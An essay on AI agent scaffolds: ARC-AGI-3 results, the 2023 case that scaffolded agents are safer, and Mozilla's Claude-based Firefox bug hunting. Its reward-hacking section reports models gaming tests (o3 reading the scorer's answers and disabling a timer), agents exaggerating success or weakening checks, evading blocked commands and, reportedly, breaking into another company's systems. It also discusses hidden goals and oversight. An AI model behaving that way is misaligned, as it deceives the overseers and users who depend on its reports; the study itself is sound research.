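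These failures may partly reflect the lack of a scaffold, because one had already produced a far better result on at least one game. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using only three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the rest. On a variant of a game labelled TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold built at Duke University and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold.

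ARC Prize concluded that a model could read the grids well enough, since it won when given the right strategy, and that such scaffolds do not carry over from games their designers have seen to new ones. The first conclusion follows from the TR87 result, but the second is less secure, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked from. The two scores show that the scaffold's benefit varied enormously even among games new to its designers.

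General-purpose tools did not make up for weak play either. OpenClaw, the general assistant described earlier, had memory and could run code. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* listed it at 5.2% on the public games.

Newer models then did much better in ARC Prize's standard scaffold. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, High, which was not its maximum.

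Most of that rise must come from the models, but the scaffold also changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation reworded its standard prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test to explicitly invite models to carry notes from one move to the next.

Training on similar puzzles may also explain some of the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 this way, since it developed the model after the format of the games became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3 and was statistically tied with two other models. In one Witness game it stated the hidden rules before its first move, but in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.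 ARC Prize credited the gain to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be partly right, and in either case the gain comes from the model's weights rather than from scaffolding.

### What the standard scaffold took away between moves

Five days after the Opus 5 result, OpenAI reported an experiment in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's researchers wanted to know why their model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, played simple games so badly. It scored 13.3% on the 25 public games in the standard scaffold. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, it scored 38.3% and generated about a sixth as many output tokens.

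On each move, the scaffold sends the model the current grid, and the model reasons privately before it answers. For example, it might conclude that a key rotates a bucket, that the bucket's direction decides where paint will land, and that four more moves would test this. It then replies with one action and a brief note. The scaffold carries out the action, keeps the reply and throws away the private reasoning.

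On the next move, the model receives the new grid, its past moves and its brief notes. It does not receive its theory about the bucket, the evidence for it or the rest of the plan unless it wrote them in its notes. It therefore has to interpret the game again from the beginning, which uses a lot of tokens and may produce a different theory each time. It also has no record of the ideas it has already ruled out, so it can waste moves retesting them.

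Truncation makes this worse by removing the moves themselves. When the history passes 175,000 characters, the standard scaffold deletes the oldest messages. The history is nearly all grids of 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell it has room for about 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes around 50 moves, so by the end of it the agent would have lost the start of that level and all of the previous five, which should have taught it the rules. Once truncation starts, the context window also stays nearly full, which OpenAI says can slightly impair a model's work.

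Each setting addresses one of these problems. With retained reasoning, each request refers to the previous response, and OpenAI's servers put the model's earlier private reasoning back into its context. Compaction, which Codex also uses, summarises a long history instead of deleting its oldest part. Once Sol had its earlier reasoning, it spent less time on each move and followed more consistent strategies. Adding compaction raised the score further and reduced the output. OpenAI published a score only for the two settings together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

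Because of the squaring, finishing the same levels in about 40% fewer moves could nearly triple the score. But Sol clearly got further as well. It finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

Losing its reasoning after every move may also explain why GPT-5.5 tended to name the right idea and then drop it. But missing memory was only part of the problem, since even with both settings on, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

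The standard scaffold was also unlike anything in Sol's training. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, so some of the 25 points may come from restoring the conditions Sol was trained under, as happened when DeepSWE-preview ran in the scaffold it was trained in.

### Perfect scores on the public games

Other developers built fuller scaffolds and beat every public game. Nvidia originally built AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) to speed up the small programs that run on graphics chips. In one study, it worked on such a program for seven days, tried more than 500 approaches and kept 40 successive versions. Nvidia then connected it to ARC-AGI-3, using Claude Opus 5 as the model. The agent finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 moves and scored 100%.

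AVO stores test results and earlier reasoning in a persistent memory outside the model's context window, so the agent can resume where it left off. A supervisor monitors the whole run and steers the agent towards another approach if it stops making progress or keeps repeating unproductive steps. The tools depend on the task. For chip programs, they let the model edit code, run it and measure its speed. For the games, they supplied each grid as text and accepted moves, but didn't describe what the moves did.

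Nvidia said AVO raised Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". Later in the announcement, its researchers warn that the difference between the two scores does not measure AVO's contribution, because the 30% comes from a different reasoning setting and test setup. The scores also come from different games, the 30% from the semi-private set and the 100% from the public set.

A better comparison uses the same 25 public games. After the Opus 5 test in July, The Decoder reported that models had solved six of them under ARC Prize's standard conditions. With AVO, Opus 5 solved all 25. The reasoning settings still differed, but a gap that large suggests the scaffold mattered a great deal.

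It is less clear that AVO's special features mattered. *VISTA* describes a scaffold that runs Opus 5 through the ordinary Claude Code product. That scaffold's interface influenced Nvidia's, and by Nvidia's account it also finished all 183 levels, in 7,542 moves. AVO used about 12% fewer moves, perhaps because of its memory or because it showed the model text where VISTA mainly used pictures. Nvidia did not test AVO with its memory or supervisor removed.

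Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler scaffold with published code, also tested with Opus 5 on the 25 public games. The scaffold saves the latest grid in one file and adds it to a log of the whole game in another. Whenever the planned moves run out, it starts a fresh copy of the agent, which can search the log and write short programs to test its ideas. The agent then writes a list of moves to a file, and the scaffold carries them out and logs the results. The agent wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games.

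A fresh copy has no retained reasoning, so its information about earlier moves has to come from what the scaffold saved. This solves the problem OpenAI identified in a different way, and it worked about as well on these games as AVO's memory did. All of these scaffolds let the agent recover what it had seen and concluded earlier, which is probably more important than any feature found in only one of them.

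The Strands code is published, so other people can check the result, but its developers could see the public games while they worked and could have tuned the scaffold to them. The scaffold builds on PRO-LONG, whose researchers could also see those games and had tested ARC-AGI-3 for ARC Prize at an early stage. Only a test on hidden games could show whether memory helps without such tuning.

### GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning

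ARC Prize ran that test in September 2026. Its paper, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares two scaffolds on the 55 semi-private games. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses retained reasoning and compaction as OpenAI designed them. Neither gives the model any advice about the games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
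|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The value of extra reasoning depends almost entirely on the scaffold. Going from no reasoning to the maximum adds 27.5 points in the standard scaffold but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter. A model that has to work the game out again on every move benefits from thinking hard each time, while one that can build on its earlier work needs only a little thought per move.

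As in the invented two-by-two grid, the credit each upgrade gets depends on which comes first. The score rises by 63.4 points between no reasoning in the standard scaffold and maximum reasoning in the adapter. Raising the reasoning first adds 27.5 points, and then switching to the adapter adds 35.9. In the reverse order, the adapter adds 61.5 points and the reasoning adds 1.9.

Oddly, the bottom two rows of the standard column show that the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model writes out its reasoning in its replies, which the standard scaffold keeps, while at the low setting it reasons privately and the scaffold discards that reasoning. The run without reasoning was also the most expensive of the twelve, which is consistent with long replies. ARC Prize has not confirmed this explanation.

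The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not explain all of the adapter's gains. The adapter still added 61.5 points at that setting. If the model really produced no private reasoning there, the gain must have come from compaction or some other difference in how the two scaffolds pass on the history.

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so differences of a point or two within the adapter column may be chance, but the differences between the columns are far too large to be. The adapter also cost less at every setting. When both scaffolds solved a game, the adapter's runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens.

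Astra also needed fewer moves than people did. At maximum effort in the adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. But the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt.

### Dividing the credit between Sol and Astra

The most widely repeated comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both are semi-private scores, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's comes from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the standard scaffold. TNW's launch report had made the same comparison without that caveat.

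In the standard scaffold at maximum effort, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Switching Astra to the adapter then added 35.9 points. Calculating the effects in the other order, with the scaffold changed first, would require Sol's semi-private score with retained reasoning and compaction. On the public games, those settings multiplied Sol's score by 2.9. If they had the same effect on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22%, so the scaffold would add about 15 points and the new model about 76.

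On that assumption, the model accounts for between 55 and 76 of the 91 points, depending on whether the model or the scaffold is changed first. The headline that the score came from the scaffold is therefore misleading too. Astra needed the better scaffold to reach 98.6%, but Sol would probably have stayed below 25% even with it.

The stronger model also seems to have gained more from the scaffold, contrary to the expectation that stronger models need scaffolds less. A full record of past moves and ideas is most useful to a model that can draw the right conclusions from it.

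The test budgets may exaggerate the progress between models. ARC Prize's policy limits a semi-private run to $10,000, and Opus 4.8 had exceeded that amount. All twelve Astra runs also exceeded it, some costing nearly five times the limit. Earlier models may therefore have had smaller budgets.

### Which scaffold is fair

At the launch, ARC Prize had said that its official leaderboard would not use a scaffold. It reasoned that a truly general system should not need help designed for one kind of task, just as the human testers had received no briefing. Developers could post results from their own scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard, which ARC Prize would normally not verify.

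OpenAI objected that the official test already used a scaffold, one that discarded the model's reasoning and deleted old messages at 175,000 characters. Both settings lowered the score. ChatGPT and Codex do neither, so OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as its products.

Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out scaffolds that were made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if a company offered them to all its customers and had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but thought this acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

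The Decoder also reported a dispute about whether the standard test had been equal for both companies' models. ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, Sol's 7.8% could not be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's new figure of 38.3% for Sol did not settle which model was better, because it was a public score and Opus 5's was a semi-private one.

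With the Astra results, ARC Prize decided to report scores from both scaffolds and label each score. The standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

This is a sensible solution because a scaffold with strategies for these games adds knowledge that the test is supposed to withhold, while memory does not. The human testers had no notepad and could not run code, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier, and the model in the original test could not. The standard score still shows whether a model can manage with very little help.

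However, the adapter makes oversight harder because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it retains. In the standard scaffold, the model has to write anything it will need later in visible notes, and Astra's notes recorded each game's rules and state in terse shorthand. One argument for the safety of scaffolds is that they keep an agent's reasoning in text that people can inspect, but here the more capable scaffold hides more of it. The Strands result suggests that a capable scaffold may not need to hide reasoning, at least on the public games, because the Strands agent kept its records in ordinary files.

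### Results since September

Several other models have now scored close to 100% with their makers' context features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation's annual review published on 4 December, reported results in both scaffolds. The table adds Claude Fable 5.2's higher score from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one figure per model.

| Model | Standard scaffold | With the provider's features | Difference |
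|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

These models score up to 31 points apart in the standard scaffold but within 2.5 points of one another with the provider's features. The order also changes, with Fable 5.2 falling from first to third. The scores with the provider's features are little help in choosing a model for long tasks, because nearly every level is solved. The standard scores still distinguish the models, but they partly reflect how well the models take notes, which matters less in a product that handles memory for them.

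Most models score far lower. ARC Prize lists scores of 5.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 2.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.6% for Inkling 2 Small, all from October or November. Yet Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark of static puzzles.

Small open models can do much better with specialised preparation. ARC Prize's competition uses the fully private games, and entries must be open source and run offline. The company Tufa Labs won the award for the first interim round, which ended on 30 June. Its agent used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt the agent, and that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see the grid as an image. The third-placed entry had a system for generating and rating several possible moves, but its best run had that system turned off.

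By December, Tufa Labs had won the competition with 72.56%. A press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, puts the second-placed team, Fields Model, 1.40 points behind and the third nearly 12 points further back. These scores are much higher than those of most small models in ARC Prize's own tests, but competitors can train their models specifically for such games, so scaffolding does not account for the whole difference.

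## The 2023 argument that scaffolded agents are safer than larger models

On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffold with the highest scores also hid more of the model's reasoning from ARC Prize. In 2023, when agents such as AutoGPT were new and rarely worked, several researchers hoped for the opposite. They argued that scaffolding could be an unusually safe route to powerful AI because people would be able to read an agent's plans and edit its goals.

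### Christiano's argument step by step

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In 2023 he argued that the team should publish more of what it was learning about agents, even if that helped other people build better ones. One of his reasons was that better agents might make AI safer. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger of losing control of AI comes mainly from scaling up black-box optimisation, in which training pushes a huge network towards some result and nobody can see how the network achieves it.
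2. A better scaffold lets a weaker model reach the same level of capability.
3. A weaker model is less likely to be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training while pursuing other aims.
4. A scaffold joins the model's calls through steps that people can read, such as a written plan or a list of subtasks. They can therefore see what the system is doing and have more places to intervene.
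5. The model chooses each step by predicting what a person would do or approve of. Nobody has to give the agent a numerical target, so it has no target to exploit.

Christiano concluded that, of two equally capable agents, the one that relies more on scaffolding and less on a larger model is safer.

Suppose a company wants an agent to cut what it pays its suppliers. In the kind of scaffold Christiano had in mind, one call to the model lists possible suppliers, another compares their prices and a third drafts an offer. If a plan included bribing a purchasing manager, the model could predict that people would reject it, and a reviewer could find the bribe in the text. If the company instead trained a network end to end to save money, training would reinforce whatever saved money, including methods that nobody had written down.

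Christiano was much less sure that anyone should speed up agents on purpose. He tentatively guessed that better agents would be good on balance, but he expected them to attract investment to AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare for its risks. He strongly discouraged people from improving agents as a way to make AI safer, since companies would make the same improvements anyway.

### One day now for half a day later

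His other reason for tolerating faster progress on agents was what he called an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, someone could later make a powerful model much more capable quickly. Making those improvements while models were weak would leave fewer for later.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would return about half a day later, when progress would be correspondingly slower. He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought that a day later was worth at least twice as much as a day now, because researchers could study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying more attention. If r is the fraction of a day returned and w is the value of a later day compared with a day now, the net benefit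 is

rw − 1

With r = 0.5 and w = 2, the result is zero, which fits his ambivalence. It is +0.8 with r = 0.9 and −0.6 with r = 0.2.

Overhangs of this kind do exist. Two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any retraining. But on ordinary software repair, finished scaffolds now differ so little that few easy gains can be left. Christiano expected r to be highest in neglected areas, because those can expand most easily later. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents as major products, so agents are no longer neglected, and the same argument would give a lower r today.

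### Where an agent's goals come from

Also in 2023, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt approached the question by asking where an agent's goals could come from. A model might imitate a goal-directed person from its training text, which he considered a minor concern. Fine-tuning might select for goal-seeking, in which case developers would not know what goals they had created. Or the scaffold might supply the goal by stating it in a prompt, asking the model for a plan, and turning each part of the plan into another prompt.

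Cotton-Barratt much preferred that capability come from scaffolding rather than larger models, because scaffolding offered what he called "transparency-by-construction". People could read an agent's plans as it made them and change its goal by editing a sentence.

He said this holds only if training has not also given the model goals of its own, because such a model may have a reason to write misleading plans, and people can then no longer trust the text. He therefore recommended training models to give helpful, truthful answers to limited questions, but not training them to succeed at whole tasks in the world. He also warned against automatically testing large numbers of scaffolds on one fixed set of tasks, which might select for hidden goal-seeking in the same way.

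Developers now reward models for completing whole tasks inside scaffolds, and *Meta-Harness* used an automated search to design scaffolds for Terminal-Bench. Today's agents are the mixture that Cotton-Barratt considered hard to trust.

### Goals written in plain language

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini developed the case for readable goals in more detail in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They define a language agent as a language model combined with text files that hold its goals, beliefs, plans and observations. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident stores its observations as sentences, and the model uses the most relevant ones to plan the next day. One resident began a day with the goal of running in a local election, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

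They argue that this design eases three problems in making AI do what people want. One is reward misspecification, in which the score used in training fails to capture the designer's goal. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent needs no such score, because someone can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue bricks", and the model has enough common sense to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it.

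Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. This can happen even when the score is right. Researchers trained one system to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. In a world with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. If a language agent's file states that the goal is to open chests and that keys are only a means to it, the agent should stop collecting keys when it has enough.

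Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model inside a language agent remains uninterpretable, meaning that people cannot tell why it produced a given output. They compare it to a human brain, whose neurons are just as hard to read. People can still usually explain one another's actions by their beliefs and desires, and they argue that the agent's files would allow the same kind of explanation.

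To show how much this might matter, they started from an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He put the chance that people permanently lose control, if human-level AI arrives, at 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%. The factors are, in order, the probabilities that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, that some unsafe systems will then seek power, that they will succeed in disempowering humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Dividing the first and third factors by ten and halving the second gives 0.05%. Reducing the first three factors by a more modest 50%, 25% and 50% gives 1.9%. The risk falls by a factor of 200 or a factor of 5, depending entirely on reductions that the two philosophers chose as illustrations.

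They also considered whether the model might develop its own goals and write plans that secretly served them. They thought this unlikely because the model would not know that its answers were steering an agent, and could keep a secret plan only in files that people could read. The first reason no longer holds, since developers train models as agents and the scaffold gives the models a list of their tools.

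### Safer at equal capability, and safer overall

Given these premises, a developer who needs a certain level of capability can serve both safety and usefulness by improving the scaffold instead of the model. The product gets better while the model, which nobody can read, stays the same.

In the invented grid introduced earlier, the weak model scores 50 in the rich scaffold and the strong model scores 60 in the plain one. Christiano compares systems like these, which have similar scores but different models. But a company could also put the strong model in the rich scaffold, where it would score 70. That system is more capable than either of the others and contains the riskier model. It may be safer than an even larger model that scored 70 without the rich scaffold, but more dangerous than any system the company had before.

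Developers can also rarely make the trade that Christiano described. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored far below Claude Opus 4.6 even with an automatically designed scaffold. A company that needs the higher score cannot get it from the smaller model with any scaffold known so far.

Even when a scaffold makes an agent both more capable and more reliable, the agent is reliable only in the sense that it does what its operator intends. Rerunning tests after every change, for example, improves a criminal's malware as much as a hospital's software.

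Yum (2024) builds a general objection on this point in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*. If language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions, they also make it easier to align AI with harmful ones. Armies, authoritarian governments and criminals have strong reasons to exploit this. Yum concludes that harmful systems would become more likely and that the strategy would probably do more harm than good.

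In the reply *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that such a trade-off may exist but disputes how Yum weighs it. Yum sets benefits such as cancer detection against harms such as surveillance and cyberattacks, most of which better models would bring anyway. Kirk-Giannini argues that Yum should count only the differences from a world in which AI research continues without any alignment strategy. Yum's list of harms also omits a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, which the strategy is mainly supposed to prevent.

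Kirk-Giannini is right about the method, and his reply removes the support for Yum's conclusion that the strategy is harmful on balance. But it does not show that the strategy is beneficial on balance, because neither philosopher estimates the two changes in risk. Scaffolds also do little to stop a malicious operator, because whoever runs an agent usually controls its scaffold and can delete the permission rules and logs. Protection against such an operator has to come from the model's refusals or from the company that provides access to the model.

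### Training and the bitter lesson

A commenter on Christiano's post disputed his picture of how people would build agents. He wrote that dividing a task among separate calls to a model hardly ever worked better than a good prompt, and that AutoGPT did not really work at all. He expected developers to train models end to end on complicated tasks, which would move planning inside the network. He considered this one of the worst ways to build agents because the result would be hard to inspect.

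Christiano answered that he expected the gaps between a model's immediate answer, its answer after written reasoning and its answer with tools to keep growing. He gave a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that each see only part of it would help about as much as written reasoning did. He thought end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

Reasoning and tools did become much more important, but he was wrong about training, because training models to reason and to work inside scaffolds has produced large gains. He also predicted that models trained this way would still reason in steps that looked comprehensible to people, and that prediction has held up better. When METR examined samples of o3's private reasoning in 2025, the text was terse and often ungrammatical, but readable.

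The kind of training matters as much as the amount. Christiano favoured having an overseer judge and reward each action before anyone knows its result. He thought this was about as safe as training a model to imitate people. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might then learn to propose actions that fool the overseer. In practice, developers have relied heavily on rewarding results, such as a correct answer in mathematics or a program that passes its tests. Scaffolded agents were supposed to make such measurable targets unnecessary.

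The computer scientist Richard Sutton had given a general reason to expect this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods using more computation eventually beat, by a large margin, methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Researchers keep building in what they know because it helps in the short term, but computation keeps getting cheaper. A hand-written procedure for dividing up a task is built-in knowledge of this kind.

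Cotton-Barratt took the objection seriously and suggested that developers could use computation to search only among scaffolds that people can read. He also suggested that they could accept some loss of performance in return for transparency, or build tools to translate whatever language an agent's parts came to use among themselves.

So far, Sutton's lesson has applied to some parts of the scaffold more than others. Claude Opus 5.5 needs no elaborate procedure to repair code, and Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools hurt its ARC-AGI-3 agent. But models still need something to run their commands and preserve their history, and neither job requires knowing how to solve the task. People can still record and restrict an agent's commands, but its thinking is largely no longer divided into small steps designed by people, and Christiano's argument depended most on that division.

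### Fowler's doubts about readable scaffolds

Stephen Fowler accepted that text passed between the parts of an agent helps oversight, but doubted that the text always means what it appears to mean. Some odd strings of characters had made GPT-3 models behave erratically, and harmful training data might make innocent-looking phrases trigger bad behaviour. He spent a few hours looking for such phrases in a simple scaffolded system and found none.

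Ambiguous instructions are a more familiar problem. According to one report Fowler cites, AutoGPT was asked only to find people advertising tax-avoidance schemes, but it then tried to report them to the British tax authority. Someone reading its goal file would have found nothing wrong, because the instruction did not specify what to do with the names.

Fowler also worried about how easy scaffolds are to change. Anyone with basic programming skills can alter one and share it, and users will copy the versions that get the most done, whatever their risks. An agent could rewrite its own prompts far more easily than its weights. The same simplicity also lets an operator lock the prompt files or restore an earlier version.

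### The forecast about reward hacking

Christiano wrote that agents seemed able to reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking appeared, a forecast that researchers can now check. The Lego system's behavior was an example of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

By June 2025, METR had found reward hacking in models from several developers. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the running scoring software for the correct answer, which the software had already calculated, and returned it. It also disabled a function that the timer relied on, so it appeared to finish almost instantly. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks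 where it could see the full scoring code.

Plain instructions made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs of each prompt.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

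Differences of two or three runs out of 20 could easily be due to chance, but cheating clearly remained common under every instruction. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times.

This is a serious problem for the argument about plain-language goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that a language model would understand what people meant. They assumed it would act on that understanding, but a model rewarded in training for high scores may pursue the score anyway.

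Later experiments support this explanation. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something unwanted. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the rate of cheating rose by 32% to 170%. On average it quadrupled in the programming situations and rose by 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, because the models without this training sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat.

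They had more success with instructions than METR did. Telling a model not to use the specific trick available reduced cheating in every model except one that rarely cheated anyway. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but had much less effect on cheating in programming. Outside an experiment, the person writing the instructions would rarely know every trick in advance.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two DeepSeek models of the same size with the same pre-training. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on examples, cheated 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, trained through reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But size cannot explain any of it, and the studies that Rogero reviews have mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. For this kind of misbehaviour,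 how a model was trained seems to matter more than choosing a weaker one.

Whether the forecast failed depends partly on what counts as serious. In mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 still failed to fix about a quarter of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so models were clearly reward hacking before they reached human-level usefulness. METR considered the harm fairly benign at the time, because the models cheated in obvious ways and openly described what they were doing. A defender of the forecast could say that serious cases came only in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to cheat on a test. By then, agents had completed software projects that would have taken a person months.

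That defence is too generous. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one METR benchmark. Rogero also reports that the research group Transluce found agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work in real programming sessions. This misconduct was flagrant or had major consequences in nearly 2% of sessions. The forecast failed because developers trained agents on measurable results, which Christiano had hoped would be unnecessary. Agents built the way he described might have cheated less, but nobody has built one that can compete with today's models.

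The same experiments also show that scaffolding can reduce cheating. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it found a file of answers meant for the grading software and copied them, which took two steps. When Thaman removed access to the folder containing that file, the same agent did the work honestly. Changes like this cut cheating across the benchmark from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. But they only block ways of cheating that someone has noticed. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, its agents tried to reach the site with other commands.

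## Firefox and machine-checked proofs: scaffolds that test what the model produces

Blocking known ways of cheating leaves others open. A scaffold can instead test the finished output with a check that the model cannot easily cheat. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used such a check to find security bugs. Anthropic and the company Axiom Math used a stricter one to produce mathematical proofs.

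### How Mozilla's system tests a suspected bug

A language model can write a plausible security bug report in seconds, but a programmer needs far longer to find out that it is wrong. Mozilla earlier asked models such as GPT-4 to read risky code and point out flaws, but got too many false alarms to use the method widely. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the system that replaced it, in which the model has to demonstrate each bug.

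The scaffold gives the model one file and instructions to find a bug there and build a test case that triggers it. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, writes a test and runs it in Firefox. If the test makes Firefox misuse its memory, a monitoring tool called AddressSanitizer reports the error. Otherwise, the model can revise or drop its guess, and no programmer has to read about it. One published bug was in Firefox's table layout code, which stored a number in a 16-bit field that cannot hold a value above 65,535. The test was a very small page that added more rows than that.

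Mozilla's engineers built this pipeline on top of their fuzzing system, which already ran Firefox on large numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. They began with Claude Opus 4.6, watching it work and adjusting the prompts, and then ran many copies in parallel on temporary machines. Later stages remove findings that match known bugs, sort the rest by severity and track each one until a fix ships.

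Some tests assume that an attacker has already taken over the part of Firefox that displays web pages, which runs in a restricted process called a sandbox. In these tests, the model may change Firefox's code, but only the code that runs inside the sandbox, because otherwise it could create the vulnerability it is supposed to find.

In April 2026, Firefox 150 fixed 271 security bugs that Mozilla had found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. April's Firefox releases fixed 423 security bugs in total, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

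### One scan of curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. He was promised access to the same model but never received it, so someone with access scanned curl for him and sent a report. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three others were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all of them real.

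For this scan, several copies of the model read the source code in parallel. The main session, which used the same model, then checked each suspected flaw by rereading the code rather than running the program. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and concluded that the excitement about it was mostly marketing.

gille-ai's *The Model Is No Longer the Bottleneck* (2026) compares the two results, 271 bugs and one, and attributes most of the difference to the scaffold. It does acknowledge that the two programs differ, but those differences are large enough to undermine the conclusion.

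| | Firefox | curl |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 21 million lines | 176,000 lines |
| Search | Many parallel jobs that ran test cases | One scan that read the code |
| Security bugs | 271 fixed in one release | 1 confirmed |
| People | Over 100 contributed code | A small security team |

Firefox has about 120 times as much code as curl. Per million lines, Mozilla fixed about 13 bugs and curl's team confirmed about 6, so adjusting for size reduces the gap from a factor of 271 to a little over 2. Curl's single confirmed bug is also too little data to estimate a rate, and its true rate could easily be higher than Firefox's.

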